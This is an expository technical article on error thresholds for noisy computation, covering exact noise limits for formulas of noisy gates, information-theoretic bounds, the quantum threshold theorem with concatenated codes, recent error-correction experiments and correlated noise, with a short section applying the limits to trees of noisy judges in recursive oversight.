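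*On Networks of Noisy Gates* (Pippenger, 1985) showed that almost all functions need only a constant factor more gates when the gates are noisy, rather than the logarithmic factor. But almost all functions of n bits need about 2ⁿ/n gates even without noise, so their circuits are far too large to build when n is large. A constant factor is also enough for many specific functions, but not for some simple ones, such as parity.

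Noise also makes computation slower. Von Neumann's NAND construction replaces each layer of gates with three, which triples the circuit's depth. *Information Theory and Noisy Computation* proves that, for some functions, reliable circuits built from noisy gates must be deeper than noiseless ones by at least a constant factor.

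## The exact noise limit for formulas of noisy gates

Von Neumann's constructions show that gates below certain error rates can compute reliably, but a better construction might tolerate worse gates. Finding a true limit requires proving that every construction fails above some error rate. Researchers have proved this for formulas, which use each gate's output only once, when the gates have two inputs or any odd number of inputs. The limit for general circuits is still unknown.

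Suppose every gate has at most k inputs and component error ε. Reliable computation by formulas is possible if there is one fixed error rate δ, below one half, such that every function of bits has a formula that is wrong with probability at most δ on every input. The formula can grow with the function, and the designer can choose any gates with up to k inputs. Hajek and Weller also allow a formula to read each input bit in many places, always without error.

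A δ of 49 per cent would satisfy this definition. Oestereich and Galvão (2017) point out in *Reliable computation from contextual correlations* that repeating the whole computation and taking a majority vote of the outputs then makes the error fall exponentially with the number of repetitions. This requires the votes to be counted without error.

### From one third to one sixth

In 1988, Pippenger proved that formulas of k-input gates can't compute reliably if ε is at least ½ − 1/(2k), which is one third for three-input gates. *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation* (Evans and Schulman, 2003) describes this as the first proof that some error rate below one half is too high. Feder extended the result from formulas to all circuits in 1989.

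For three-input gates, there was still a wide gap between one third and the 9.471 per cent that von Neumann's method reaches with many rounds of voting. Hajek and Weller closed it in 1991, when they proved that 1/6 is the exact limit for formulas. Evans and Schulman then found the limit for every odd k:

β_k = ½ − 2^(k−2) / (k · C(k−1, (k−1)/2)),

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from n.

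This expression comes from the slope of the error map for a majority vote among k inputs. Suppose that each input is wrong independently with probability η. A small change in the reliability of one input affects the result only if the other k − 1 inputs are evenly split, so that this input decides the vote. When η is ½, all 2^(k−1) patterns of the other inputs are equally likely, and C(k−1, (k−1)/2) of them are even splits. Adding up the effects of all k inputs gives the slope at ½:

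s_k = k · C(k−1, (k−1)/2) / 2^(k−1).

If the inputs are only slightly better than coin tosses, a perfect vote therefore multiplies their advantage by s_k. Noise in the gate multiplies it by 1 − 2ε. The vote helps only if (1 − 2ε)s_k is greater than 1, so ε must be below ½ − 1/(2s_k), which is β_k.

The slope at ½ determines whether a noisy vote can increase any advantage, because the map is steepest there. When the inputs are more reliable, even splits are rarer, so each input has less influence on the result. Therefore, if a noisy vote can't increase a tiny advantage, it can't increase a large one.

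| Inputs per gate (k) | Slope at ½ (s_k) | Limit for formulas (β_k) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.500 | 16.7% |
| 5 | 1.875 | 23.3% |
| 7 | 2.188 | 27.1% |
| 9 | 2.461 | 29.7% |
| 101 | 8.039 | 43.8% |

The limit approaches one half slowly as the number of inputs per gate, k, grows. For large k, it is about 0.63/√k below one half, so halving the gap takes four times as many inputs. Gates that fail 40 per cent of the time need at least 39 inputs, and gates that fail 49 per cent of the time need about 3,900. These figures assume that a gate with thousands of inputs fails no more often than a gate with three.

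### Remembering one bit

Above β_k, majority gates can't reduce errors. To show that no other gates can take their place, Hajek and Weller compared computing a function with the simpler task of remembering one bit. Evans and Schulman extended their argument to all odd k:

1. Take a function that depends on more than k^(L−1) variables. The last L − 1 layers of a formula have room for at most k^(L−1) of them, so at least one variable, x, enters only below those layers. Its value has to pass through at least L gates.
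2. Set the other variables to constants for which the correct output still depends on x. The formula now only has to carry the value of x to the output.
3. Describe each wire by two error rates, one for x = 0 and one for x = 1. The inputs to a gate come from separate branches, so for a given x their errors are independent. Under this condition, if ε is at least β_k, no k-input gate preserves x better than a majority gate.
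4. The final error is therefore at least as high as after L rounds of majority voting that start from perfect copies of x. This error approaches one half as L grows.

With three-input gates that fail 20 per cent of the time, for example, ten rounds of voting lead to an error of 42.1 per cent. Any formula for a function that depends on more than 19,683 variables (3⁹) must therefore be wrong at least 42.1 per cent of the time on some input. For a function of ten variables, the same argument shows only that the error is at least 30.2 per cent, so gates noisier than the limit may still be good enough for small problems.

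The same limits appear in typical formulas as well as the best ones. In *Computing with Noise*, Mozeika, Saad and Raymond (2009) studied large random networks of noisy gates with methods from the physics of magnets. A network of three-input majority gates could preserve one bit through any number of layers if the gates failed less than 1/6 of the time. Above 1/6, the bit faded exponentially from layer to layer, as a magnet loses its magnetisation above a critical temperature.

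### Gates with an even number of inputs

Votes among an even number of inputs can tie. In *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates*, Falk Unger explains the difficulty in terms of balance. A gate is balanced if it outputs 1 for exactly half of its input patterns, as a three-way majority gate does. A two-input AND gate outputs 1 for one of its four patterns, and a two-input OR gate for three. Such gates treat 0 and 1 differently, so the calculation can't simply start from an error rate of one half.

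For NAND gates, we can follow the probability x that a wire carries a 1. If both inputs are 1 with probability x, independently, the output is 1 with probability

g(x) = ε + (1 − 2ε)(1 − x²).

Let x₀ be the fixed point of this map. Near x₀, each gate multiplies a small deviation by −2(1 − 2ε)x₀. The minus sign appears because NAND reverses the message. The deviation grows only if 2(1 − 2ε)x₀ is greater than 1. At the limit, x₀ equals 1/(2 − 4ε), and substituting this into g(x₀) = x₀ gives

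8ε² − 12ε + 1 = 0,

so ε = (3 − √7)/4, or about 8.856 per cent. This is roughly eight times the 1.07 per cent that von Neumann's bundles of NAND gates tolerate.

Evans and Pippenger (1998) showed that formulas of NAND gates can compute reliably when each gate's error rate is below 8.856 per cent, but not when it is above. Their proof of the upper limit covered only NAND gates and assumed that the formula's inputs were noisy too. Unger proved that no formula can compute reliably at or above this limit, whatever mix of the 16 possible two-input gates it uses, even if its inputs are noiseless.

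Unger's proof is harder than the proof for odd k because some gates strengthen a signal even when the noise is above the limit. His example is an OR gate that fails 10 per cent of the time. Each of its inputs is 0 with an average probability of 80 per cent, and this probability differs by 10 percentage points depending on the value of x. In the output, the difference is 12.8 points. But the average probability of a 0 has fallen to 61 per cent, and if two such outputs enter another such gate, the difference shrinks to 12.6 points. Unger therefore weighted the difference by a function of the average probability, chosen so that the weighted signal never grows and the noise eventually reduces it.

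The exact limit is unknown for gates with four, six or any larger even number of inputs. Mozeika and Saad found that randomly generated formulas of balanced four-input gates have a limit of 1/6, the same as for three-input gates. Unbalanced gates might tolerate more noise, as they do in the two-input case, where no balanced gate can reduce errors.

These results also depend on each wire carrying only a 0 or a 1. Tan and colleagues showed that if wires can carry a third value, two-input gates can compute any function of bits at error rates up to 1/6, almost twice Unger's limit. Their construction uses the third value to signal an error.

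### Information lost at each gate

Pippenger's proof used information theory instead of tracking error rates through particular gates. He thought its strength was that it works equally well for any type of gate, and its weakness was that it doesn't seem to give the exact limit.

The argument is based on how much information a wire carries about an input bit x. If x is a fair coin toss, this ranges from zero bits for an unrelated wire to one bit for a perfect copy. Sun shows that when a gate flips its result with probability ε, the output keeps at most a share (1 − 2ε)² of the result's information about x. Such a limit on how much information survives a noisy step is called a strong data-processing inequality. When ε is 10 per cent, the maximum share is 64 per cent. A result that differs from x 40 per cent of the time keeps almost 64 per cent of its information, while a perfect copy of x keeps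 only 53 per cent.

In a circuit, x may reach the output along several paths. The output's information about x is at most the sum over these paths of (1 − 2ε)^(2m), where m is the number of gates on the path. Each gate can join up to k paths, so if k(1 − 2ε)² is at most 1, adding layers loses information at least as fast as adding paths can supply it. Sun shows that the output's information about the n inputs, measured for each input separately, then adds up to at most one bit. At least one input contributes no more than 1/n of a bit, so the error approaches one half as n grows. Reliable computation is therefore impossible if ε is at least

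½(1 − 1/√k),

which is 21.1 per cent for three-input gates. Evans and Schulman first derived this bound, which improves on Pippenger's. If we assume instead that a gate passes on a share 1 − 2ε of the information, the same calculation gives Pippenger's limit of ½ − 1/(2k).

Below the limit, the inequality gives a minimum for how much deeper a noisy circuit must be than one with error-free gates. If three-input gates fail 10 per cent of the time, a reliable circuit for a function of many variables needs at least about 1.7 times the minimum depth of an error-free one.

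For formulas of three-input gates, the bound of 21.1 per cent is higher than the true limit of 16.7 per cent because it assumes that a gate can combine all the information on its inputs without loss. The information in a weak signal is proportional to the square of its advantage over a coin toss. Three equally weak inputs carry three times the information of one, so combining them without loss would multiply the advantage by √3, or about 1.73. A majority vote multiplies it by only 1.5, so it loses a quarter of the information even if the gate is noiseless.

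No one knows whether circuits can tolerate more noise than formulas. Every formula is also a circuit, so circuits of three-input gates can compute reliably when the noise is below 16.7 per cent, and the information bound shows that they can't at 21.1 per cent or above. For two-input gates, the answer is unknown between 8.9 and 14.6 per cent. The proof for formulas doesn't apply to circuits because one earlier failure can affect two inputs of the same gate. Hajek and Weller suggested that an inequality about correlated signals might overcome this problem, and Unger conjectures that his limit also holds for circuits. Shutty, Wootters and Hayden (2020), in *Tight Limits on Nonlocality from Nontrivial Communication Complexity*, know of no set of gates for which the limits for formulas and circuits differ. *Doeblin Curves* (2026) extended the information approach to circuits whose gates have more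 than two possible values.

### Why computing gates can be worse than voting gates

Hajek and Weller also had to show that every error rate below 1/6 is tolerable. Like von Neumann, they alternate computing with enough rounds of voting to bring the error on each wire close to its stable rate, η₀. The hard part is finding a computing gate that doesn't destroy the signal when η₀ is high.

With ε at 15 per cent, η₀ is 31.1 per cent. Suppose a NAND gate receives two inputs with this error rate, both of which should be 1, so its output should be 0. Before adding its own noise, the gate outputs 0 only if both inputs are right. This happens 47 per cent of the time, so voting would strengthen the wrong answer.

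Hajek and Weller replaced NAND with a three-input gate called XNAND, which reads one copy of the first bit and two independent copies of the second. If the two copies agree, XNAND gives the same output as NAND. Unlike NAND, it is balanced. If each input is wrong with probability η, XNAND is wrong with probability η or 2η(1 − η) before its own noise, depending on the correct values of the bits. Both are below one half whenever η is. The gate's own noise brings the error closer to one half, but can't push it past one half unless the gate fails more than half the time.

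Voting and computing therefore have very different requirements, as Oestereich and Galvão state. The majority gates that vote have to fail less often than β_k, while the XNAND gates that compute can fail at any rate below one half. For example, if the voting gates fail 8 per cent of the time and the computing gates 40 per cent, voting reduces the error on each wire to about 10.7 per cent. One computing step then raises it to as much as 43.8 per cent, and twelve more rounds of voting bring it back to about 12 per cent.

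These twelve rounds require 531,441 copies of everything below them. Close to the limit, the number is far higher. If all gates fail 15 per cent of the time, a computing step raises the error from 31.1 to as much as 45 per cent. Reducing it to 33 per cent again takes about 40 rounds of voting, which require about 10¹⁹ copies for a single computing step.

The construction also needs gates that fail with a precisely known probability, which Hajek and Weller call "reliably unreliable" gates. If ε is only an upper bound on the failure rate, they could show only that the limit lies between 8.415 per cent and 1/6. With XNAND, making one input more accurate can make the output less accurate. Suppose the first bit should be 1 and the second 0, and each input is wrong 31.1 per cent of the time. Before its own noise, the gate is wrong 42.9 per cent of the time. If the copy of the first bit becomes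 perfect while the other inputs stay the same, the gate is wrong 52.5 per cent of the time. The impossibility result is more robust, since it also holds for gates with different error rates, as long as each rate is at least β_k.

Shutty and colleagues studied a more extreme case of unequal noise, with perfect XOR gates and noisy AND gates. An XOR gate outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The exact limit for formulas of these gates is an AND error of 1/6, compared with 8.856 per cent when all two-input gates are equally noisy. The improvement is possible because a three-way majority vote needs only one AND gate:

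majority(a, b, c) = ((a XOR b) AND (a XOR c)) XOR a.

If the XOR gates are perfect, this vote fails exactly as often as its AND gate, so the limit of 1/6 applies. Perfect XOR gates can compute the parity of any number of bits without error, but they can't correct errors by themselves. So when the AND gates fail with probability 1/6 or more, some functions still have no reliable formula.

XNAND can also be built from one AND gate and several XOR gates, and even a very unreliable AND gate is good enough. Oestereich and Galvão describe one that picks at random from four rules: always output 0, copy the first bit, copy the second bit, or output 1 if the two bits are equal. Each rule disagrees with AND on a different one of the four input patterns, so the gate is wrong 25 per cent of the time whatever its inputs. This gate can do all the computing, but a vote built from it would be useless because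 its error rate is above 1/6.

Shutty and colleagues proved that this pattern holds generally. They define an amplifier as a combination of gates that strengthens a slight bias in independent inputs. If a designer can choose between circuits at random, reliable computation is possible exactly when the available gates can form both an amplifier and a NOT gate that works more than half the time. Reliable computation with any noisy gates therefore requires restoring steps.

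### Applying the limit to a tree of judgements

Suppose every judge in a tree reads three yes-or-no answers and gives a yes-or-no verdict, which is wrong 20 per cent of the time whatever the answers are. If the errors are independent and each verdict is used only once, the limit of 1/6 applies. Because 20 per cent is above that limit, no arrangement of such judges can reliably answer every question that depends on a large number of facts, however many extra votes the designer adds.

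If the judges are wrong 10 per cent of the time, a reliable tree exists for every question that a formula can express. But the designer has to find one, and it may be too large to be practical. Even in a well-designed tree, three-way votes by these judges can't reduce the error below about 15 per cent.

Neither conclusion holds if the judges make the same mistakes. If all judges fail together 20 per cent of the time and are otherwise perfect, the final answer is wrong at most 20 per cent of the time. This counts as reliable computation, even though each judge's error rate is above the limit of 1/6. If they fail together 10 per cent of the time, which is below the limit, voting does not reduce the error rate.

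The limit also changes if a computer program counts the votes. A program makes practically no counting errors, so the one-half rule for independent votes applies instead of β_k, and the judges have to be right more than half the time on every question in the tree. If the answers are long texts, a program may be unable to tell which agree. Another judge then has to compare them, and that judge's errors count towards the noise in the vote.

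Finally, the theorems assume that the designer already has a correct formula. Hajek and Weller start from a formula that would give the right answer with perfect gates and replace those gates with noisy ones. In recursive oversight, people or models also have to decide how to split the question into subquestions. If they leave out one that matters, the final answer can be wrong even if every judge is perfect.

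## Concatenated codes and the quantum threshold theorem

Von Neumann's methods copy bits and take votes among the copies. Neither step works for the data in a quantum computer, so quantum error correction needed another way to add redundancy.

A qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, can be in a superposition of 0 and 1, written α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. Measuring it gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|². The qubit then stays at the measured value, which erases α and β. No physical process can copy an unknown quantum state, so there are no copies to vote on, and reading the qubits to count votes would destroy the data. Errors are also more varied, because a bit can only flip, whereas α and β can drift by any amount. Aharonov and Ben-Or, in *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation with Constant Error Rate*, recall that some scientists thought protecting quantum information from noise would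 be impossible.

### Checking for errors without reading the data

A quantum code spreads one qubit of data, the logical qubit, over several physical qubits. A simple code with three physical qubits stores α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ as α|000⟩ + β|111⟩. No single physical qubit carries α and β, so the three are not copies of the original qubit.

To look for a flipped qubit, we add a helper qubit that starts at 0, flip it if the first data qubit is 1, and flip it again if the second is 1. The helper ends at 0 if the two data qubits agree and at 1 if they differ. In an undamaged block they agree in both |000⟩ and |111⟩, so measuring the helper gives no information about α and β. If the first qubit has flipped, the state is α|100⟩ + β|011⟩. The first two qubits then differ in both parts of the superposition, while the second and third still agree. From these two results, called the syndrome, we can infer that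 the first qubit is wrong, and flipping it back restores the data.

A qubit can also suffer a phase flip, which turns α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ into α|0⟩ − β|1⟩. The three-qubit code can't detect this, but Peter Shor's nine-qubit code can. In *The Role of Correlated Noise in Quantum Computing*, Staudt (2018) explains that the code uses three groups of three qubits. A phase flip changes the sign in one group, and comparing the groups shows which one.

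Any damage to one qubit is a combination of four cases: no error, a bit flip, a phase flip, or both flips. Measuring the syndrome forces the qubit into one of these cases and shows which correction to apply. For example, if a qubit has drifted slightly towards a flip, the measurement usually finds no error and returns the qubit to its original state. Occasionally it finds a complete flip, which we can undo.

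Shor's code has distance 3, which means that it can correct one damaged qubit per block. A code of distance 5 can correct two.

### Why one fault is harmless

A computer also has to apply gates to the encoded data. These gates and the gates used to detect errors each fail with probability p, the physical error rate. Aliferis, Gottesman and Preskill, in *Quantum Accuracy Threshold for Concatenated Distance-3 Codes*, analyse a construction that replaces each gate of the original circuit with a gadget, a group of physical gates that performs the same operation on encoded qubits. Error correction on each block follows every gadget. Preparing a qubit, measuring it and leaving it idle for one time step also count as operations, because each can fail.

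A gadget must not spread damage within a block. This is easy to arrange for many gates. For example, a gate between two blocks can be built from physical gates that each act on one pair of qubits, the first qubit of each block, then the second of each, and so on. If one of these physical gates fails, it damages at most one qubit in each block.

Consider an extended gadget, which consists of a gadget and the error corrections immediately before and after it. Suppose that exactly one operation in it fails:

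1. If the fault is in a correction before the gadget, one block enters the gadget with one damaged qubit. The gadget doesn't spread the damage within a block, and the corrections afterwards repair it.
2. If the fault is in the gadget itself, each block leaves with at most one damaged qubit, which the corrections afterwards repair.
3. If the fault is in a correction after the gadget, one damaged qubit may remain. The data are still recoverable, and the next correction repairs the damage.

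A failure therefore requires at least two faults in the same extended gadget. The extended gadget must include the corrections before the gadget, because errors left over from one step can combine with a fault in the next.

The bound comes from counting pairs of operations, as it did for the five calls that tolerate one failure. If operations fail independently with probability p, an extended gadget with c pairs of operations fails with probability at most cp², so the threshold p_th is 1/c.

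### Squaring the error at every level

Concatenation means encoding the parts of a code in the same code again, level upon level. Each physical qubit becomes a block of qubits, and each physical gate becomes a gadget with its own error corrections. If p_k is the error rate after k levels, then

p_(k+1) = c·p_k².

Multiplying both sides by c gives c·p_(k+1) = (c·p_k)², so the quantity c·p_k is squared at each level. After k levels it equals (cp)^(2^k). Since c is 1/p_th,

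p_k = p_th (p/p_th)^(2^k).

For instance, an extended gadget with 45 operations contains 990 pairs, so its threshold is about 10⁻³. The table applies the formula to three physical error rates.

| Levels of encoding | p = 10⁻⁴ | p = 9 × 10⁻⁴ | p = 2 × 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻⁴ | 9 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻³ |
| 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 8.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 4 × 10⁻³ |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.6 × 10⁻² |
| 3 | 10⁻¹¹ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.26 |

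If the error rate starts at a tenth of the threshold, three levels of concatenation make errors ten million times rarer. If it starts at 90 per cent of the threshold, three levels only about halve it. At twice the threshold, the upper bound on the error rate, which comes from applying cp² at each level, grows with every level. The true error rate might still fall above 1/c, but the argument no longer guarantees it.

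In von Neumann's triplicated circuits, the error could never fall below ε, because an ordinary gate always performed the last vote. Concatenation avoids this limit because it also protects the gates that do the correcting. First-level gadgets carry out the second-level corrections, and when p is 10⁻⁴, they fail at a rate of only 10⁻⁵. The data stay encoded until the final measurement, and the theory assumes that a classical computer then decodes the results without error. Aliferis and colleagues note that if this decoding were as noisy as the rest, the final error could not fall below roughly the physical error rate.

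The recursion corrects errors at every level while the computation is running. Aharonov and Ben-Or point out that the smallest blocks need correction most often, because errors damage them fastest, and that their correction continues while larger blocks are being corrected. Repeating the whole computation without protection would not help, because a run of a billion operations with p at 10⁻⁴ contains about 100,000 faults, so every repetition would almost certainly be wrong.

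Unlike a further level in a tree of questions, a further level of concatenation leaves the original task unchanged and only adds protection.

### The cost of each level

If a gadget and the corrections after it contain at most ℓ operations, each operation of the original circuit becomes at most ℓ^k physical operations after k levels of concatenation. With ℓ = 45, one original operation becomes up to about 91,000 physical operations after three levels.

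At a physical error rate of 10⁻⁴, three levels are enough to run a billion operations with a 1 per cent risk of failure. A fourth level reduces the error per operation to 10⁻¹⁹. The computation could be 100 million times longer at the same risk, with each operation needing only 45 times more resources.

The number of physical operations needed depends heavily on how far p is below the threshold. When p is 9 × 10⁻⁴, reaching an error rate of 10⁻¹¹ takes eight levels of concatenation, which can require up to about 17 trillion physical operations for each original one.

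For a circuit of L operations, the number of levels grows as log log L. The overhead per operation therefore grows as log L raised to the power log₂ ℓ, which is about 5.5 in this example. With von Neumann's multiplexing, the overhead grows only in proportion to log L.

### The theorem and its proofs

Under the threshold theorem, as Aliferis and colleagues state it, a noisy quantum computer can simulate any quantum circuit to any desired accuracy if each operation fails independently with a fixed probability below p_th. Simulating a circuit of L operations takes on the order of L(log L)^(log₂ ℓ) operations. The computer must be able to work on many qubits in parallel and replace used qubits with fresh ones.

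Only the positions of the faults have to be random and independent. An adversary may choose what the faulty operations do, and even coordinate them.

Aharonov and Ben-Or, Alexei Kitaev, and Knill, Laflamme and Zurek published the first versions of the threshold theorem in 1997 and 1998. Shor had already shown how to compute with encoded qubits, but his scheme needed lower physical error rates for longer computations. It used a single level of encoding, with blocks that grew with the computation. Aharonov and Ben-Or kept the block size constant and applied the code recursively, which gave a threshold that doesn't depend on the length of the computation. They estimated the threshold at about 10⁻⁶ in the best case and did not try to optimise it.

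Aharonov and Ben-Or used codes that correct at least two errors per block, as did Kitaev. Knill, Laflamme and Zurek used a code that corrects only one, but they stated their criterion for the threshold without proving it. The proof is difficult for such a code because neighbouring extended gadgets overlap, with the correction after one gadget also serving as the correction before the next. Three faults can make both extended gadgets fail if one is in the shared correction and one is on each side of it. First-level failures are therefore not independent, even though the physical faults are, and squaring the error at the second level requires independence.

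Aliferis and colleagues solved this problem by changing how they count failures. If the earlier extended gadget has at most one fault outside the shared correction, they count only the later gadget as a failure. The counted failures are independent, so the same argument works at every level.

They also improved the estimate of the threshold. Many pairs of faults do no harm, so they used a computer to count only the pairs that can cause a failure. This gave a proven threshold of at least 2.73 × 10⁻⁵, the highest at the time, which corresponds to c of about 37,000.

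### Why simulated thresholds are higher

Simulations suggest that quantum computers can tolerate far more noise. Many of them study the surface code, which places qubits on a square grid and checks only groups of neighbouring qubits. Enlarging a single patch of the grid increases the code's distance without nesting codes. *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) simulated patches with distances from 3 to 17 and found a threshold of 0.7 to 0.8 per cent, more than 250 times the proven bound for concatenated codes. Predicted thresholds range from about 0.7 to 1.1 per cent, depending on the noise model and the decoder, the program that infers errors from the syndromes.

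These values are consistent with the proof, which shows only that the threshold is at least 2.73 × 10⁻⁵. Part of the difference comes from the codes. The proof must also hold for the most harmful faults an adversary could choose, whereas simulations usually draw errors at random, and random errors often cancel out or do no damage. The proof covers every level of encoding, but the simulation's threshold is an extrapolation from 100,000 runs of each case on patches of limited size.

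The threshold also depends on the choice of construction. Aliferis and colleagues cite Knill's numerical estimate of about 3 per cent, roughly 1,100 times their own bound. His scheme uses other methods to build gates that are good enough for a concatenated code, and only part of his analysis had a rigorous proof.

For codes such as the surface code, the logical error rate is roughly proportional to (p/p_th)^((d+1)/2), where d is the distance. Increasing d by 2 therefore divides the logical error rate by

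Λ = p_th/p,

which researchers call the suppression factor. In the simulation, a distance-17 patch had a logical error rate about 15 times lower than a distance-3 patch when p was 0.5 per cent. That is a factor of about 1.5 for each of the seven steps, as the formula predicts for a threshold of 0.75 per cent.

### Experiments below the threshold

Most experiments also measure Λ. Researchers store a logical qubit in codes of increasing distance, correct errors repeatedly and compare the error rates per round. If Λ is above 1, the hardware is below the threshold for that code.

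In an early surface-code experiment, increasing the code distance barely reduced the logical error rate. The rate was 3.028 per cent per round at distance 3 and 2.914 per cent at distance 5, according to *Awesome Quantum Computing Experiments* (2025), a survey of published results. In 2024, Google reported a much larger improvement on a superconducting chip, with Λ = 2.14. *Mind the gaps* (2025) notes that the error rate roughly halved from distance 3 to 5 and again from 5 to 7. The distance-7 code used 101 qubits and had an error rate of 0.143 per cent per round. Its logical qubit lasted 2.4 times as long as its best physical qubit.

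The measured factor depends on the decoder as well as on the chip. *Modular Neural Decoder for Surface Code Memory and Logic on Superconducting Processors* (2026) reanalysed Google's public data and found a Λ of about 1.9 with a neural network and 1.56 with a standard matching algorithm.

Other groups have since seen the logical error rate fall as code distance increases on superconducting chips. A Chinese team saw this with codes up to distance 7 on its Zuchongzhi 3.2 processor, as Geo News reported in *China challenges Google in quantum error correction with Zuchongzhi 3.2 processor* (2025). *Demonstration of Logical Error Suppression in a Surface Code Memory* (2026) found the same trend on an IBM Nighthawk processor, though on selected patches of the chip.

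A Harvard-led group uses 448 neutral atoms as qubits, according to Harvard Gazette's *A potential quantum leap* (2025). *Architectural mechanisms of a universal fault-tolerant quantum computer* (2025) reports that the error per round was 2.14 times lower at distance 5 than at distance 3, which matches Google's figure by coincidence. *Quantum Technologies* (2026) explains that the atom experiment compared two distances over four rounds and used information about lost atoms, whereas Google fitted a trend across distances. The group estimates that the threshold could be about 1.15 times lower over many rounds, too little to cancel the improvement.

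The largest reported factor comes from Quantinuum's trapped-ion processor, Helios. In *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026) tested colour codes, a related family, at distances 3, 5 and 7. The error rates per round were 5.5 × 10⁻⁴, 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁶, which gives a Λ of about 12. The last rate is uncertain because it comes from only three failures in 29,000 runs of 20 rounds each. Google's chip had reached a Λ of only 1.56 with a colour code.

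These experiments enlarge one code, so they don't test concatenation. In *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions*, Berthusen, Lavasani and colleagues (2026) added one level of concatenation on Helios. They started with a ten-qubit code that stores two logical qubits, and encoded each pair of its physical qubits in a four-qubit code. This doubled the number of physical qubits to 20 and reduced the error per logical qubit and round from 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ to 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, a factor of about 4.5. They measured only one of the two main types of error, the one they expected to be more common. Because they added a single level, and with a different code, the result doesn't show whether the error would keep squaring with each added level.

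Storing data is easier than computing with them, as it was for von Neumann's circuits. *Surface code logical operations on a superconducting quantum processor* (2026) simulated logical gates at the chip's present error rates and found that the chip was close to the point where larger codes stop helping. With physical error rates halved in the simulation, larger codes clearly reduced the logical error. On Helios, Lavasani and colleagues ran random sequences of logical gates and measured an error per two-qubit operation of 7 × 10⁻⁴ at distance 3 and 7 × 10⁻⁵ at distance 5. However, these were Clifford gates, which can't perform every quantum computation without additional resources.

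## Correlated noise in quantum computers

The basic threshold theorem assumes that operations fail independently. As Staudt notes, physicists generally consider this unrealistic and expect errors to be correlated in space, in time or both. Theorists have since proved versions of the theorem for several kinds of correlated noise. None of these versions covers errors that affect a large part of the computer at once with a fixed probability, and experiments on superconducting chips have found such errors.

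### A weaker condition than independence

The theorem works because two faults in the same extended gadget are much rarer than one. Independence guarantees this, but *Fault-tolerant quantum computation versus Gaussian noise* (Ng and Preskill, 2008) describes a weaker condition that is also enough: for any r operations picked in advance, the probability that all of them fail must be at most p^r. An adversary may coordinate faults across the whole computer, as long as each additional target makes the attack rarer by a factor of p. Failures of first-level gadgets then satisfy the same condition with a smaller p, so the argument repeats at every level of concatenation.

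The condition excludes events that hit many operations together. Suppose every operation on the chip fails in one time step out of ten billion. This hardly changes the error rate of a single operation, but any ten operations in the same step fail together with probability at least 10⁻¹⁰, so p would have to be at least 10 per cent. For a hundred operations, it would have to be at least 79 per cent, far above any known quantum threshold. Long computations may still succeed because the event is so rare. But even a larger code on the same chip can't reduce the logical error rate below about 10⁻¹⁰ per step.

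### Noise with a memory

Physicists describe noise as an interaction between the qubits and their environment, which they call the bath. Noise is Markovian if the bath keeps no information about earlier gates. If the noise is non-Markovian, information can pass from a qubit into the bath and return later, so an error may depend on a much earlier event. Noise is local if each interaction involves only a few qubits. Long-range noise can also link two distant qubits when no gate connects them.

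Aharonov and Ben-Or's early proof covered correlations that decay exponentially with distance or time. Terhal and Burkard (2004), in *Fault-Tolerant Quantum Computation For Local Non-Markovian Noise*, objected that this model has no direct connection to a physical description of qubits and their environment. Robert Alicki and colleagues had started from such a description and argued that fault tolerance may be impossible if the environment has a long memory.

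Terhal and Burkard proved that a threshold exists even if the noise has unlimited memory, as long as it is local. In their model, each qubit has its own bath, and two baths can interact only while a gate acts on both their qubits. Information about earlier errors can pass between baths only during these interactions.

When the qubits' environment, or bath, has a memory, a gate has no independent error probability, because its effect depends on what the bath has stored. Terhal and Burkard therefore bounded the noise strength, which is the qubit-bath coupling strength multiplied by the gate duration. Noise strength is an amplitude, so the corresponding error probability is roughly its square.

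A limit on amplitude is stricter because amplitudes can add up. Suppose each gate turns a qubit slightly too far, with an error amplitude of 0.001 and so an error probability of one in a million. If the directions are random, the error probability after 100 gates is about one in 10,000. If every gate turns the qubit in the same direction, the amplitude grows to 0.1 and the error probability to 1 per cent. The proof has to allow for this worst case. Ng and Preskill note that the threshold for noise strength is of the same order as the one for error probability. A threshold of 10⁻⁴ for noise strength therefore corresponds to an error probability of only about 10⁻⁸.

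### Interactions at a distance

Aharonov, Kitaev and Preskill (2005), in *Fault-tolerant quantum computation with long-range correlated noise*, allowed any two qubits to interact all the time. Let ‖H_ij‖ be the strength of the unwanted interaction between qubits i and j, measured by its largest possible effect on any state of the qubits and the bath. Let t₀ be the duration of a gate. A threshold exists if, for every qubit i and at every moment,

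t₀ · Σ_j ‖H_ij‖ < S₀,

where S₀ is a positive constant that doesn't depend on the size of the computer. The sum covers all other qubits, so many weak interactions can do as much harm as one strong interaction.

This condition determines how quickly interactions must weaken with distance. If qubits are arranged in D dimensions, the number at distance r from a given qubit grows as r^(D−1). If each interaction weakens as 1/r^z, these qubits together contribute about r^(D−1−z). The sum over all distances stays finite in an arbitrarily large computer only if z is greater than D. On a flat chip, interactions must therefore decay faster than 1/r². The interaction between electric dipoles decays as 1/r³, which is fast enough on a chip but not in a three-dimensional block.

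One interaction can damage two qubits at once, so as few as r/2 interactions may cause r simultaneous faults. The effective noise strength per operation is therefore on the order of √S, where S is the largest sum at any qubit. Aharonov and colleagues put the threshold for the effective strength at about 10⁻⁵ or higher, which makes S₀, the threshold for S, about 10⁻¹⁰. They called this estimate discouraging but probably much too pessimistic. It assumes that all harmful combinations of faults reinforce each other, and it ignores simple precautions such as placing the qubits of one block far apart.

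*Sufficient Condition on Noise Correlations for Scalable Quantum Computing* (Preskill, 2012) extended the theorem to interactions among any number of qubits. In the simplest version, the summed strength of all k-qubit interactions involving any one qubit must be at most a^k, where a is below about 10⁻⁵. The limit is therefore about 10⁻⁵ for noise that acts on single qubits, 10⁻¹⁰ for pairs and 10⁻¹⁵ for groups of three.

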